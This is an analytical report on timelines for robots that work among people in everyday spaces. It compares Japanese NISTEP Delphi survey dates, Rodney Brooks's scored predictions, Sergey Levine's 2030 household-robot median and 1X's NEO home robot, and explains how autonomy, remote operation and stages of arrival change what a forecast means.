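# Timelines for socially capable robots in everyday human spaces

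## What it means for a robot to share everyday space with people

A socially capable robot can do its task among untrained people, and follow the social expectations of the place, without a human controlling it. People built everyday spaces such as homes, shops, pavements, stations and care homes for themselves, not for machines. Industrial robots have mostly worked elsewhere, behind fences or among staff who know how they move. Companies and researchers have been predicting for years when robots will move into everyday spaces. These predictions are hard to compare, partly because people can use the same words to mean quite different machines and events.

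In *The Social Co-Robotics Problem Space* (2013), Laurel Riek, then a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, described the research problem in a way that still holds up fairly well. She used "human social environments" to mean any surroundings where a robot works close to people. The robot need not be sociable. Her example is a machine that empties the dishwasher. It may never speak to anyone, but people walk around it, and their expectations limit what it may do.

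The more familiar label "social robot" has a different meaning. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro, 2019) applies it to robots that designers deliberately built for social interaction, with at least one of six abilities, such as conversing, expressing emotion or keeping up a relationship. This definition includes Paro, a robotic baby seal that doesn't have to cross a room, but might exclude a parcel robot that has to move through crowds and has no face or voice.

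Riek listed six difficulties: changing surroundings, learning from the people there, staying useful after the novelty wears off, reading faces and gestures, social norms, and public concerns such as privacy. She doubted that anyone could define some of these problems, let alone compute a solution. She could imagine a general solution to the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, that would work in any vehicle, but not one for a robot that helps a severely disabled person through the day, because the subtasks are endless and how a robot attempts each one depends on its body.

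Her terms from complexity theory are loose (she calls creativity "likely NP-Complete", citing an article in *Art Education*), and some of her argument has dated. She ranked reading human signals as intractable because it requires machines that understand language, but the review *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports that researchers now use large language models to build robots for complex social interaction from end to end. Her point about changing surroundings does not depend on language and has aged better. So has her practical suggestion to aim for "good enough" robots and ask what is the least they must do and how much failure people will excuse.

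### Three abilities in one lobby

A robot carrying a parcel through an office lobby at nine in the morning to a desk on the fourth floor has to deliver it, move safely and behave acceptably.

A robot delivering a parcel in a shared building has to complete the delivery, avoid hurting anyone and be considerate, and it can fail at any one of these while managing the other two. It might cross the lobby without touching or bothering anyone, then fail to deliver the parcel because it cannot press the lift button. It might reach the desk on time, play a polite "excuse me" in the narrow part and keep to the correct side, but roll over somebody's toes on the way. People in the building will also ask the manager to get rid of a robot that delivers the parcel and hits nobody, but drives between two people in mid-conversation, passes a third at thirty centimetres and stands in the lift doorway while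 its software replans.

Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, make much the same distinction. They describe a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goal while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets no worse. Besides safety, their principles include comfort, politeness, compliance with norms and legibility (people can tell where the robot is heading). They treat these principles as objectives that the robot has to optimise alongside its main one, and whose weights depend on context. For example, a hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite.

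Physical safety and social ability overlap somewhat. Francis and colleagues count it as a safety failure if a robot's behaviour leads people to injure themselves, even without contact, and a robot whose path is easy to read is also less likely to hit anyone. But in practice a robot can have the first without the second. Hospital delivery robots navigate robustly and have largely overcome early worries about physical safety, according to *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, yet they don't understand what patients need. Someone has to assign and schedule every job, and in a busy department the nurse in charge does it. In Stanford Magazine's *Will They Eat Our Lunch*, the researcher Pamela Hinds describes co-workers who become annoyed when delivery robots get stuck or stand in the way.

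### Who is nearby, and what the operator controls

In a fenced factory cell, the operator controls nearly everything. Parts arrive in known positions, and nobody is inside while the arm moves, so the robot's social behaviour hardly matters. A warehouse is less controlled because people walk around in it, but the employer chose and trained them and can rearrange the floor to suit the machines.

In July 2026 Rodney Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that mobile robots from Robust.AI, the company he co-founded, run in North American warehouses and factories with no remote staff. Any worker can grab a robot by its body or handlebar and redirect it. This works well among colleagues, but it would be strange to rely on it in a railway station.

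In a home, the operator cannot control the layout. Steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture differ from one house to the next, and Brooks, who also founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, thinks outsiders badly underestimate how much this matters. But the residents stay the same and can get used to the robot. In a public place, the people also change constantly, and most of them are bystanders who neither chose to use the robot nor learned how to deal with it. Brooks notes that bystanders cannot communicate with a driverless Waymo taxi as they would with a human driver, so they and the taxi cannot cooperate. Care homes fall in between, with trained staff, frail residents and visitors sharing the same corridors.

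A good record in one of these settings is therefore weak evidence about how a robot will perform in another. Ten thousand hours in a warehouse provide good evidence about its motors, batteries and mapping, but much less about how it will behave around a toddler.

### Autonomy and distant help

Robots can be fully autonomous, remotely assisted or remotely operated, and the three can look identical to a passer-by. A fully autonomous robot does its task with no remote human help. With remote assistance, the robot acts by itself but sends a request to a distant human when it is stuck. With remote operation, the distant human directly controls the robot's movements.

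Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, draw the line for cars in a way that carries over to robots. A driving system senses its surroundings, plans a path and acts on the steering and brakes. If the vehicle uses the distant person's input only for sensing or planning, that person is assisting. If the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators, that person is driving. The equipment on the desk does not decide the matter. Someone with a steering wheel might steer straight over a dark patch on the road, and the car's software might treat this only as a hint that the patch is a shadow, then choose its own path. (Shi and colleagues use "remote operation" for both arrangements and "remote driving" for direct control. For robots with arms, the narrower sense of direct control is more useful.)

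In the lobby, a remote person who marks a patch of glare as ordinary floor is assisting the robot, while one who moves its arm to the lift button is operating it. Assisting can still be demanding. Shi and colleagues point out that an assistant may direct a vehicle into an area where it had detected an object, which takes it outside the conditions it was designed for. The vehicle can then no longer avoid collisions reliably, so the person has to keep watching.

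One robot can also mix the modes. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* mentions experimenters who approve each sentence from a language model before the robot speaks it. Many laboratory studies go further, using a "Wizard of Oz" set-up in which a human secretly supplies the robot's intelligence. Riek thought this risky when the hidden human does things that robots may never be able to do. Such a study can show how people react to a capable robot, but it is not evidence that such a robot will exist soon.

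Nobody can score a forecast about robots unless it specifies how much human help they may receive. Suppose someone predicted in 2018 that driverless taxis would be serving American cities by 2026. Waymo's cars have nobody in the driving seat, but by Brooks's account, remote staff can command them to ignore a dead traffic light or give up on a right turn, and gig workers come to shut doors that passengers leave open. The forecast came true if "driverless" meant having no driver in the car, but failed if it meant operating without human help.

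In his 2018 forecast, Brooks meant "really driverless" services, but in 2026 he decided to count remotely assisted ones too. He was open about the change, which made his forecast easier to refute because he had predicted that such services would not arrive before a certain year. The same change would help a forecaster who had predicted early arrival. The food-delivery robots now on some pavements also raise the question of how much human help to allow. By Brooks's count, each delivery involves at least three people: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over.

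### Which arrival the date refers to

A predicted date may refer to a laboratory demonstration, an expensive product, an affordable product or common use, and these can be decades apart. A demonstration counts only if it works repeatedly. Brooks complains that the "homes" in videos of humanoids (robots of roughly human form) are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody in them. An expensive product has to work in houses its makers have never seen, and an affordable one has to do so at a price ordinary households can pay. Common use is vague without a number, such as a share of households.

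In his first list of dated predictions, from January 2018, Brooks predicted that a robot that could get around almost any American home would reach its first three stages no earlier than 2026, 2030 and 2035, respectively. People quoting the list correctly could therefore give dates up to nine years apart, depending on which stage they meant.

Brooks discusses why the gaps are so long in an August 2026 post, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. Brooks argues that people jump between four different time scales.

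- **Research.** A new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a really solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. Neural networks took about sixty years by his count. After the breakthrough comes a gold rush, with a major tweak every six months or so, and outsiders mistake that pace for the pace of the whole.
- **Hype.** This clock can run very fast. Brooks saw no advertisements for "AI agents" on San Francisco buses in mid-2025, and a year later he could hardly find a bus without them.
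- **Deployment at scale.** Software typically needs twenty years or more to go from solid product to mass adoption, and hardware longer. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987. He rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, and in 2026 he still called the company's scale tiny beside the number of cars in San Francisco.
- **Reshaping the economy.** Electrification, container shipping and the like each took over fifty years of continuous deployment.

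Brooks picked these examples without a systematic count, and he has a stake in the subject as a co-founder of a robot company. When a reader asked under the post whether the cycles are getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made in every one of his examples. His reply puts the burden of proof on optimists but does not settle the question.

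Brooks gave a better answer in 2018, when another reader pointed to the rapid spread of mobile phones. He wrote that phones could spread alongside what people already had, whereas driverless cars need a share of a city's limited space, so somebody has to lose something. By that reasoning, a robot in a private home, which takes space only from its owner, could spread faster than one on a crowded pavement.

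### Reading a dated forecast

A median date is the middle answer when respondents' dates are put in order. If five experts answer 2030, 2034, 2040, 2070 and "never", the median is 2040. It would still be 2040 if the last two had both said 2041, so a median alone doesn't show how far the experts disagree. Some surveys instead collect probabilities, average them and report the year in which the average reaches 50%, which can give a different year for the same people. A median calculated on the assumption that the event will happen at some point will be earlier than one that allows for "never".

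A forecast such as 20% by 2035 is one point on a curve, with the probability rising for later years. Events with a one-in-five chance do happen, so the robot's arrival in 2034 would not by itself make the forecast wrong. The fair test is to score many such forecasts together. One standard measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the robot arrives in time and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not, and a lower average is better. Someone still has to judge whether the robot arrived, and that can be disputed if it relies on an unseen remote operator.

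Brooks dates his predictions with his own labels, using NET for no earlier than a given year, BY for by a given year, and NIML for not in his lifetime, which he takes to mean not before 2050. A NET date is only a lower bound, so it is correct if the event comes that same year, a century later or never. A long run of correct NET dates shows that a forecaster resisted other people's optimism, but it doesn't help much in estimating when a robot will arrive. A BY date gives an upper bound, and Brooks provides one less often. For dexterous robot hands, he gave NET 2030 and BY 2040, adding "I hope!" after the second.

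A no-earlier-than (NET) date of 2030 is compatible with a survey median of 2045, and one person could hold both, though people sometimes treat such figures as if they were incompatible. A NET date of 2030 does conflict with a 30% chance by 2029.

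## What surveys of experts and forecasting panels say about dates

Japan's government has asked experts to predict when future technologies will arrive about every five years since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which is under the science ministry, runs the survey using the Delphi method, in which the same people answer the same questions twice and see the group's first answers before the second round. Recent surveys have included questions about robots for homes, shops and care.

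In 2019 the median respondent expected robots that help elderly people live independently to be available in Japan by 2030, but the wording of the topic is open to many interpretations. Respondents in 2015 had expected a similar robot by 2026.

### How the Delphi survey works

For the 2019 survey, 74 experts on seven committees wrote 702 topics, according to NISTEP's *Preliminary Delphi Results of the 11th Foresight Survey* (2019). Each topic is a sentence or so about something the committee hoped to see by 2050. In February and March, 6,697 people answered a web questionnaire, and in May and June, 5,352 answered again after seeing the first results.

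Respondents rate how important each topic is to Japan and how competitive the country is in it, and NISTEP converts these ratings to scores between −2 and +2. Respondents also pick policies that would help and give two dates, which NISTEP defines as follows.

- **Technical realization** means that the technology has reached its intended performance somewhere in the world. NISTEP's example is a technology whose path to development has become clear in the laboratory.
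- **Social realization** means that people in Japan can use the technology as a product or service. For some topics it means widespread use, and for topics about society it can mean a new institution or a consensus.

A clear path in the laboratory is an easier standard to meet than a demonstration that works repeatedly. The technical and social dates also refer to different places. A care robot on sale only in Boston would meet the technical definition but not necessarily the social one.

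Respondents choose "already realized", "2025 or earlier", one of five bands of five years up to 2050, "2051 or later", "will not be realized" or "don't know", and NISTEP publishes a median year estimated from these answers. If 100 people give a date, with 40 choosing 2025 or earlier and 30 choosing 2026–2030, the fiftieth person in order falls a third of the way through the 2026–2030 band, so the median is about 2027. The results tables don't give the spread of answers.

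### Robot topics in the 2019 round

The topic nearest to a care robot combines equipment that supports the thinking and movement of elderly and mildly disabled people, so that they can live independently, with self-driving technology for robots that travel short distances slowly. The 175 respondents put technical realization at 2028 and social realization at 2030. They rated the topic 1.47 for importance, and NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019), the English summary of the round, lists it as one of the two computing topics in which Japan was most competitive.

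A powered walking frame might satisfy that wording, and so might a machine that cooks, tidies and detects when its owner has fallen. The two could arrive decades apart.

Another topic covers life-size personal robots and telepresence robots that shop or meet people on their owner's behalf. Its dates were 2029 and 2031. Because a person controls a telepresence robot remotely, the topic combines remote operation with autonomy, and even a remote-controlled screen on wheels could count as fulfilling the forecast. The 167 respondents rated the topic only moderately important, with a score of 0.50, halfway between "neither high nor low" and "high".

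The medians were 2026 and 2029 for robots that would run factories, shops, warehouses and home deliveries without staff. Warehouses and doorsteps are such different places for a robot that readers can learn little about any of the four settings from one date for all of them.

The latest of these dates was for a social consensus on how people should live with machines, including new principles for machines and corresponding laws. The 77 respondents gave 2035 for both its technical and social realization. By these forecasts, care robots would arrive about five years before that consensus.

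Respondents also thought that the obstacles change between technical and social realization. For the care robots, 77% chose more research funding as a means to technical realization, and 52% chose legal and regulatory changes. For social realization, the share choosing legal changes rose to 75% for the care robots and was 74% for unstaffed shops and deliveries.

The robot dates look much like the dates for everything else, which is a reason to doubt them. Of the 107 topics in the field of computing and services, 84 had a technical date between 2026 and 2030, and 104 had a social date between 2026 and 2035. The care robot got a technical date of 2028 and a social date of 2030. The disappearance of cables from the devices people handle got the same two dates, though it needs better wireless links rather than a machine that can work around a frail person. It is more likely that many respondents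 tick one of the next two bands for anything that seems possible but hasn't happened yet than that both were really nine years from technical realization.

The short gap between the 2029 and 2031 dates is also hard to believe. It is only two years for personal robots, even though that topic explicitly includes their spread. The longest gap in the whole field was six years, for everyday payments in cryptocurrency. Brooks allows twenty years or more for hardware to spread, so going from laboratory to widespread use in two years would be extraordinarily fast for a life-size machine. Unless "spread" means a few thousand units, the 2031 date is too early even if the 2029 date is right.

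### How the dates moved between rounds

*A proposal of a new foresight platform considering of sustainable development goals* reproduces several robot topics from the 2015 survey round. One describes intelligent robots that family members control remotely to help elderly and mildly disabled people living far away. Respondents expected this to be technically possible in 2024 and widespread in 2026.

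In 2015, the two forecast dates were nine and eleven years away. The 2019 dates for the care robot were also nine and eleven years away, so the expected wait had not shortened in four years.

This comparison has weaknesses, though. A relative controls the 2015 robot, while the 2019 topic requires some self-driving, so the later committee may have set a harder task. The survey method also changed. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, explain that NISTEP analysed the 2015 answers from before respondents saw each other's views. The 2019 figures come from after that step. Repeating the questions is enough to push some dates later.

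Forecast dates for computing as a whole also moved later. In NISTEP's 2015 survey round, respondents expected about 95% of computing topics to be technically realized within ten years, by 2025. By 2019, most of the expected dates for technical realization had moved to the second half of the 2020s.

The twelfth round covers the years to 2055. NISTEP's *Request for Cooperation in the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2024) announced about 836 topics in eight fields. The first questionnaire ran from 20 June to 31 July 2024, and NISTEP planned to send a second in August and September to those who had answered the first. It published the Delphi results as Research Material 346 in 2025, and published the general report, No. 208, on 6 March 2026.

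*Scenario Survey of the 12th Science and Technology Foresight* (Okamura, Ogura and Kurogi, 2025) gives social-realization dates for a handful of the new topics. One topic, dated 2038, is that wide use of AI, robots and similar technologies creates new jobs, diversifies ways of working and halves average working hours. Because this forecast is about working hours, it could fail even if robots were widespread, since employers might produce more instead of cutting hours.

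The closest topic from 2019 describes AI automating most work, so that about 30% of the working-age generation does not work. Its social date was 2036. We can learn hardly anything from the two-year difference, because halving hours is a different outcome from 30% of people not working.

Two survey items unrelated to robots match more closely. In 2019, respondents gave 2033 as the social date for a medium that would record a person's experience, including sensations and state of mind, and let others share it. The twelfth-round version adds real-time sharing and an AI model, and its date is 2037. Over about five years, the forecast date became four years later. One pair is weak evidence, and the newer item describes a more demanding technology, but the shift resembles the one between the care-robot items of 2015 and 2019.

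The five topics that scored highest for importance in the twelfth round concern battery recycling, urban flooding, river embankments, protection against hacking and weather forecasting, not robots (Koiwai, 2026). Importance is separate from timing, but research money may go to the topics rated most important.

NISTEP also held workshops on the futures that people want, which Okamura and colleagues distinguish from its Delphi survey of plausible futures. For the workshops, 46 specialists worked on scenarios for 2045–2055, and 40 members of the public commented on the drafts. In one scenario, robots do 70% of the work and people 30%, because people have chosen to leave some of it unautomated to make room for originality. This split is a hope, so it would be wrong to quote it as a Japanese prediction for 2055.

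### Housework

In a smaller Delphi survey, *Technology Developers' Views on the Feasibility of Automating Housework*, Nagase, Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2024) asked 65 experts in Britain and Japan about automating 17 kinds of housework and care. On average, the experts expected automation to save 39% of the time spent on this work within ten years. They also estimated the price range of the products that would do it.

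Hours saved are easier to interpret than "realization", because a household can compare them with its own week. But the figure doesn't show how much of the saving would come from robots in the home rather than from, say, a better washing machine or online grocery orders. A 39% average could also mean that machines would do nearly all of some jobs and almost none of others, rather than 39% of each, which would matter greatly to a family caring for someone with dementia.

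The differences among the experts are more informative than their average. Japanese men gave significantly lower estimates than British men for 12 of the 17 tasks. Engineers in Japanese companies stood out, and their estimates were still significantly lower after Nagase and colleagues controlled for other characteristics. But the Japanese experts mostly expected lower prices, so they weren't more pessimistic about everything.

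Nagase and colleagues connect this with the small share of housework that Japanese men do. Drawing on time-use surveys from both countries and interviews with the experts, they conjecture that traditional roles at home and little interest in housework shaped the men's answers, along with features of Japanese manufacturing. Alternatively, company engineers may know more about what it takes to ship a reliable product, in which case their low estimates are the ones to trust. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody yet knows how much time automation will save.

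The average depends on who the researchers invite. A panel with more British men or fewer Japanese company engineers would probably have given an average above 39%.

The table puts the dates side by side. Except for the housework figure, they are medians, and the wording of each event is shortened.

| Event | Setting | Survey | Technical realization | Social realization in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
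| Safer communication and nursing-care robots that spend less time in contact with people | Care | NISTEP, 2015 round | 2020 | 2025 |
| Support robots controlled by distant relatives become widespread | Homes | NISTEP, 2015 round | 2024 | 2026 |
| Unstaffed factories, shops, warehouses and home delivery | Workplaces, shops and doorsteps | NISTEP, 2019 round | 2026 | 2029 |
| Robots support independent living and drive themselves slowly over short distances | Homes and neighbourhoods | NISTEP, 2019 round | 2028 | 2030 |
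| Personal or telepresence robots shop and meet people for their owners | Shops and public places | NISTEP, 2019 round | 2029 | 2031 |
| Consensus on how people and machines live together | Society as a whole | NISTEP, 2019 round | 2035 | 2035 |
| AI and robots create jobs and halve average working hours | Workplaces | NISTEP, 12th round | Not given | 2038 |
| Automation saves 39% of time spent on housework and care | Homes in Britain and Japan | Nagase and colleagues | Not asked in this form | Within ten years of the survey |

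### Who answers, and what repetition adds

According to MEXT, Japan's science ministry, NISTEP surveys a core group from its own network of commissioned experts, plus people it reaches through cooperating organizations, so the sample is not random. For the twelfth round, JSMS's *Request for Cooperation with the Expert Questionnaire* (2024) passed the invitation to the learned society's members and encouraged them to share it with colleagues who had specialist knowledge. People interested in a technology are probably more willing to fill in a long form about its future, which would skew the dates early.

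The mix of respondents also changes from round to round. People from companies and other non-academic employers made up 36.4% of respondents in 2015 but 15.2% in 2019, while the academic share rose from 49.1% to 67.3%. If Japanese company engineers are as cautious about robots in general as they are about housework, their smaller share should have made the 2019 dates earlier. The care-robot dates moved later anyway, which makes the slippage slightly more convincing.

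The field that includes robots also covers quantum computing, blockchain and electronic voting. Of its 794 respondents, between 156 and 175 answered each of the three topics on care, personal and work robots. The published medians don't separate the answers of people who build robots from those of people who read about them.

Delphi surveys are supposed to improve on a single poll by letting people reconsider their answers. Yokoo and Koshiba examined the effect of this in the 2015 round. The median date changed in about a fifth of the topics, usually moving two or three years later. The range of answers shrank in about half of the topics, to around five years. Dates for use in society moved more often than dates for the laboratory, and distant dates moved more often than near ones.

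In the meantime, the respondents had learned what other respondents thought but nothing new about robots. This can help if people who know little move towards the answers of people who know more. But a table of totals doesn't show who gave which answer, so a specialist with a good reason to say 2045 may switch to 2030 because most others guessed it. Yokoo and Koshiba still consider repeating the questionnaire useful for topics with many unknowns, provided that it is made easier to answer. Their figures show that repetition produces agreement, but not that the agreed date is more accurate.

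Fashion also influences which topics the committees choose. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *Changes in Forecasts about Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, searched every round for topics that mention AI. They found 14 in 1992, none in 2010, 29 in 2019 and 44 in the twelfth round, roughly in step with the booms in AI research. In three rounds from 1997 to 2005, the committees included an AI chip that understands emotions, and its importance score fell from 64 to 49 out of 100 over that period. The committees keep replacing one socially capable machine with another, so readers can't follow a single one through fifty years of forecasts.

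### How earlier topics turned out

*Have the Technologies in Past Foresight Surveys Come About?*, a 2010 NISTEP article, reviews the first five survey rounds and reports that about 70% of topics had been realized in some form. The share was high for topics on health, safety and the environment and low for those on transport and energy. Technologies that respondents had expected early were more likely to have arrived, so the order of the predicted dates was somewhat informative.

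But "in some form" is a generous criterion, and a success rate measured decades later doesn't show whether the predicted dates were right. A topic that respondents expected in 1985 and that arrived in 2005 would count among the 70%. The reasons for failure are more useful here. Technical problems were the most common, and infrastructure topics often failed because of cost as well. In communications, some topics were displaced by a different technology that did the same job. The same could happen to robots that shop for their owners, since supermarkets already deliver groceries.

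The dates forecast for robots in 2015 have now arrived, but the topics are worded too loosely to judge whether the forecasts came true. One topic is the introduction of technologies that make communication and nursing-care robots safe and shorten their contact with people, expected in society by 2025. "Introduction" could mean a pilot in one care home or ordinary use across the country. Another topic, the remotely controlled family robot, was expected to be "widespread" by 2026, but no number defines "widespread".

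For conversation, which is easier to judge, the experts' dates were too late. In 2019, 242 respondents estimated when dialogue technology would be able to communicate with people without seeming unnatural. Their median dates were 2028 for technical realization and 2030 for use in Japan. Kishimoto and Tomizawa write that ChatGPT, released to the public at the end of 2022, converses naturally enough to feel like talking to a person. If that counts, the technology took less than four years to arrive, while the median respondent expected it to take nine. Judging by the slipping dates, the same kind of panel had expected care robots too early, so a reader cannot correct Delphi dates by adding a fixed number of years.

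## Dated predictions and targets, and how earlier ones turned out

Delphi respondents answer anonymously, so none of them has to explain a missed date. Rodney Brooks, by contrast, published a list of dated predictions under his own name on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every January until 2050. Company heads, governments and banks have also published dates for robots, often earlier than his, and several of those dates have already passed.

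### Brooks's list from 2018

Five of the predictions are about robots that would live or work among ordinary people. The right-hand column shows what Brooks wrote about them in July 2026.

| What the robot does | Date given in 2018 | Verdict in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gets around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No demonstration so far, and both product dates "in real danger" |
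| Gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | Correct, declared 18 months early |
| Takes a parcel from the vehicle to just inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration NET 2025, in service NET 2028 | Correct, declared 18 months early |
| Seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| Has a real idea of its own existence, or understands people as a six-year-old does | NIML (not before 2050) | Open |

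Brooks uses "physical help" to mean getting people in and out of bed, washing them and helping them use the toilet, with one robot doing several of these jobs. He knows of no robot that can do even one of them repeatedly, and he now thinks such a robot will arrive long after 2028. He blames a lack of money. In 2018 he expected research funders to start taking the ageing of the population seriously, but they didn't. The Japanese experts' 2030 date for robots that support independent living doesn't contradict his view, because their wording is much looser.

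On parcel delivery, Brooks recalls a 2019 film by a large American car maker and a humanoid robot company, in which a humanoid climbs out of a van, passes a single scooter lying on a wide pavement, goes up three steps and leaves a package at the door. He thinks robots are not much closer to doing this for real than they were then. This is an expert's impression, and he offers no test results to support it.

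Brooks scores his own predictions, and a "no earlier than" (NET) prediction can be wrong only if the event happens before the date. He therefore marked two correct because engineers had made no progress. Under his rules, a lack of progress can't make his predictions about home-navigation products wrong either. Yet he writes that those predictions are in danger because nobody has demonstrated the ability in a laboratory, and he calls his whole list a little too optimistic. Both remarks make sense only if he expected the robots to arrive fairly soon after the NET dates. Anyone who used his dates as a timetable would so far have expected the robots too early, even though nearly everyone in 2018 considered him a pessimist.

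He predicted that the first laboratory demonstration of a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't fall into obvious patterns would come no earlier than 2023. ChatGPT came out a few weeks before that year began. Whether it fitted his description then is debatable, but it was close. Conversation is also where the Japanese experts' dates turned out too late.

Since January 2025 Brooks has kept a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived sooner than he predicted but depend on people whom the companies don't mention. He made a concession on this point by counting remotely assisted taxis, though he still excludes any taxi with an employee in a front seat. Even with remotely assisted taxis counted, his prediction that fifty large American cities would not have such services before 2028 holds easily, since Waymo was aiming for ten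 in 2026.

Rodney Brooks will also have to decide whether a home robot counts if a person steers it remotely. Suppose a company sells a robot in 2029 that gets around cluttered houses because a remote worker guides it past obstacles. Under his 2018 wording, the robot can't navigate the house, but under the rule he now uses for taxis it might count, and his prediction of "no earlier than 2030" would then be wrong.

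### The prediction for the decade to 2036

In March 2025 Brooks added a prediction about humanoids for 2026 to 2035. As he restates it in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", and walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be near people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems. A good robot hand on sale in 2033 would refute this, so the prediction is riskier than most of his "no earlier than" (NET) dates. But he gives no measure for "pathetic", and he allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic.

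Brooks also expects the meaning of "humanoid" to widen, as that of "self-driving" did, to include machines with wheels, simple grippers and one or three arms. If such a machine is loading dishwashers in 2036, its maker could say that humanoids have arrived, and Brooks could say that he predicted the change in meaning.

The same post lists twelve things that anyone who believes the heads of humanoid companies has to accept. Ten describe the robots of January 2026. According to Brooks, they had done no practical work, grasped things painfully slowly, and had never shown the finger skills their makers promised. Videos showed them working autonomously, but in live demonstrations a remote operator controlled the arms, and every plan for customers' homes relied on such operators. The robots were unsafe to stand near when walking, couldn't get up after a fall, ran for minutes on a charge, couldn't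 plug themselves in, and couldn't steady or lift a person. The other two are the promises that robots will do many or all human jobs within a few years and that homes and businesses will adopt them far faster than any earlier technology.

Brooks's claim about practical work was too strong when he wrote it. BMW says that Figure's robots moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over about 1,250 hours at its South Carolina plant in 2025, as Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports, although the plant had to add safety barriers. Short battery life and the lack of self-charging are ordinary engineering faults that a later model could fix. The inability to lift people is harder to fix because it conflicts with safety. Brooks notes that many makers are turning to lightweight robots, which do less harm when they fall but are too weak to hold up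 an elderly person.

Some company leaders agree with much of this. At an industry meeting in late 2025, one founder after another tried to lower expectations, according to the *Wall Street Journal* story that Brooks quotes. Kaan Dogrusoz, head of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s.

### Levine's five years

In a September 2025 interview, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Dwarkesh Patel gave 2030 as Sergey Levine's median date for robots that can run a household entirely on their own. Levine is a Berkeley professor and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose AI models for controlling robots.

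Levine was less definite. Asked for a year, he said he thinks less about when the work will be finished than about when robots become useful enough to start improving through use. For a robot as good as a human housekeeper, he said a single-digit number of years was reasonable "if we work on it and we're a bit lucky" and things went to plan. Patel pressed him for a number, asking whether it was more than five. "I think five is a good median," Levine replied. A median leaves equal chances of an earlier and a later date, so it should not assume good luck. If the five years assume that the research goes well, his true median is later than 2030.

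His reasons are more useful than the number. He expects what he calls a flywheel, in which a company releases a robot that does one job well enough for people to want it, collects the robot's experience in real surroundings, and uses it to train a version that can do a wider range of jobs. He argues that coding assistants developed this way, first completing single functions and later taking on larger pieces of work. People near the robot speed up the process by correcting it. At first, his team had to control robots remotely to produce training data, but once the model was good enough, they could also improve it by standing beside the robot and telling it to pick up the cup and put it in the sink.

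Patel brought up driverless cars, which Google began working on in 2009. Early demonstrations were impressive, but more than ten years passed before the public could use the cars. Levine answered that 2025 is a better year to start than 2009, when engineers could build a perception system that worked in a demonstration but not one that worked everywhere. Language and vision models now also supply some common sense, such as what is likely to happen to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign. Mistakes with household objects also usually do little harm, which is why a parent may let a child wash the dishes unsupervised but not learn to drive that way.

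The argument that mistakes are easy to correct applies to laundry but not to care. A robot can refold a shirt, but it can't undo dropping a resident between the bed and the wheelchair. Levine accepts that some tasks are safety-critical and hopes that common sense will cover them. He could therefore be right about housekeeping and Brooks right about care.

Levine and Brooks also disagree about housekeeping. Levine's 2030 date is compatible with Brooks's prediction of an expensive home robot no earlier than 2030, but not with his prediction that robot hands will remain pathetic beyond 2036, because a robot with such hands couldn't keep house. The underlying disagreement is about data. Levine expects robots in use to collect the experience they need, while Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind. If Brooks is right, putting more robots in homes will produce a great deal of data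 but little extra skill.

Levine also hoped that a first useful robot would be out in the world within "one or two" years, or by September 2027 at the latest. He counts a robot as useful if it does something people want done, and does it well enough for real use. A robot vacuum cleaner meets that standard, so the interesting part of the claim is whether the first robot's experience will help the next one do a different job.

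### Companies selling to homes

1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, has set the nearest date of any company for putting a humanoid in ordinary homes. It began taking pre-orders for its robot NEO in October 2025, and a year later its order page still listed the first US deliveries for 2026, at $20,000 a robot. Market Business News reports that subscriptions at $499 a month will come later and that NEO will reach other countries from 2027. In March 2026, *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) prematurely described 1X as already renting the robot out.

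Even if 1X delivers NEO to customers on time, the robot will not yet be socially capable, because a human will have to steer it through the harder chores. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article of November 2026, reports that the first owners will get a robot that does only basic tasks by itself. For anything it hasn't learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it.

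Bernt Børnich, the founder of 1X, is selling NEO at this stage because he thinks a robot can learn more in homes, which differ from one another and keep changing, than in a factory. Each remote session also trains NEO's software. He describes a social contract in which the buyers of 2026 provide data from their homes, though 1X says that sharing is optional. This is Levine's flywheel, driven partly by data from customers who pay $20,000 for the robot.

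Owners can also control NEO themselves from anywhere in the world. This makes it a fair match for a robot that Japanese experts predicted in 2015, which people would use to help elderly relatives who live far away. The experts were about right on when someone would offer such a robot. But they also expected it to be widespread in Japan by 2026, and 1X won't ship NEO outside the United States before 2027.

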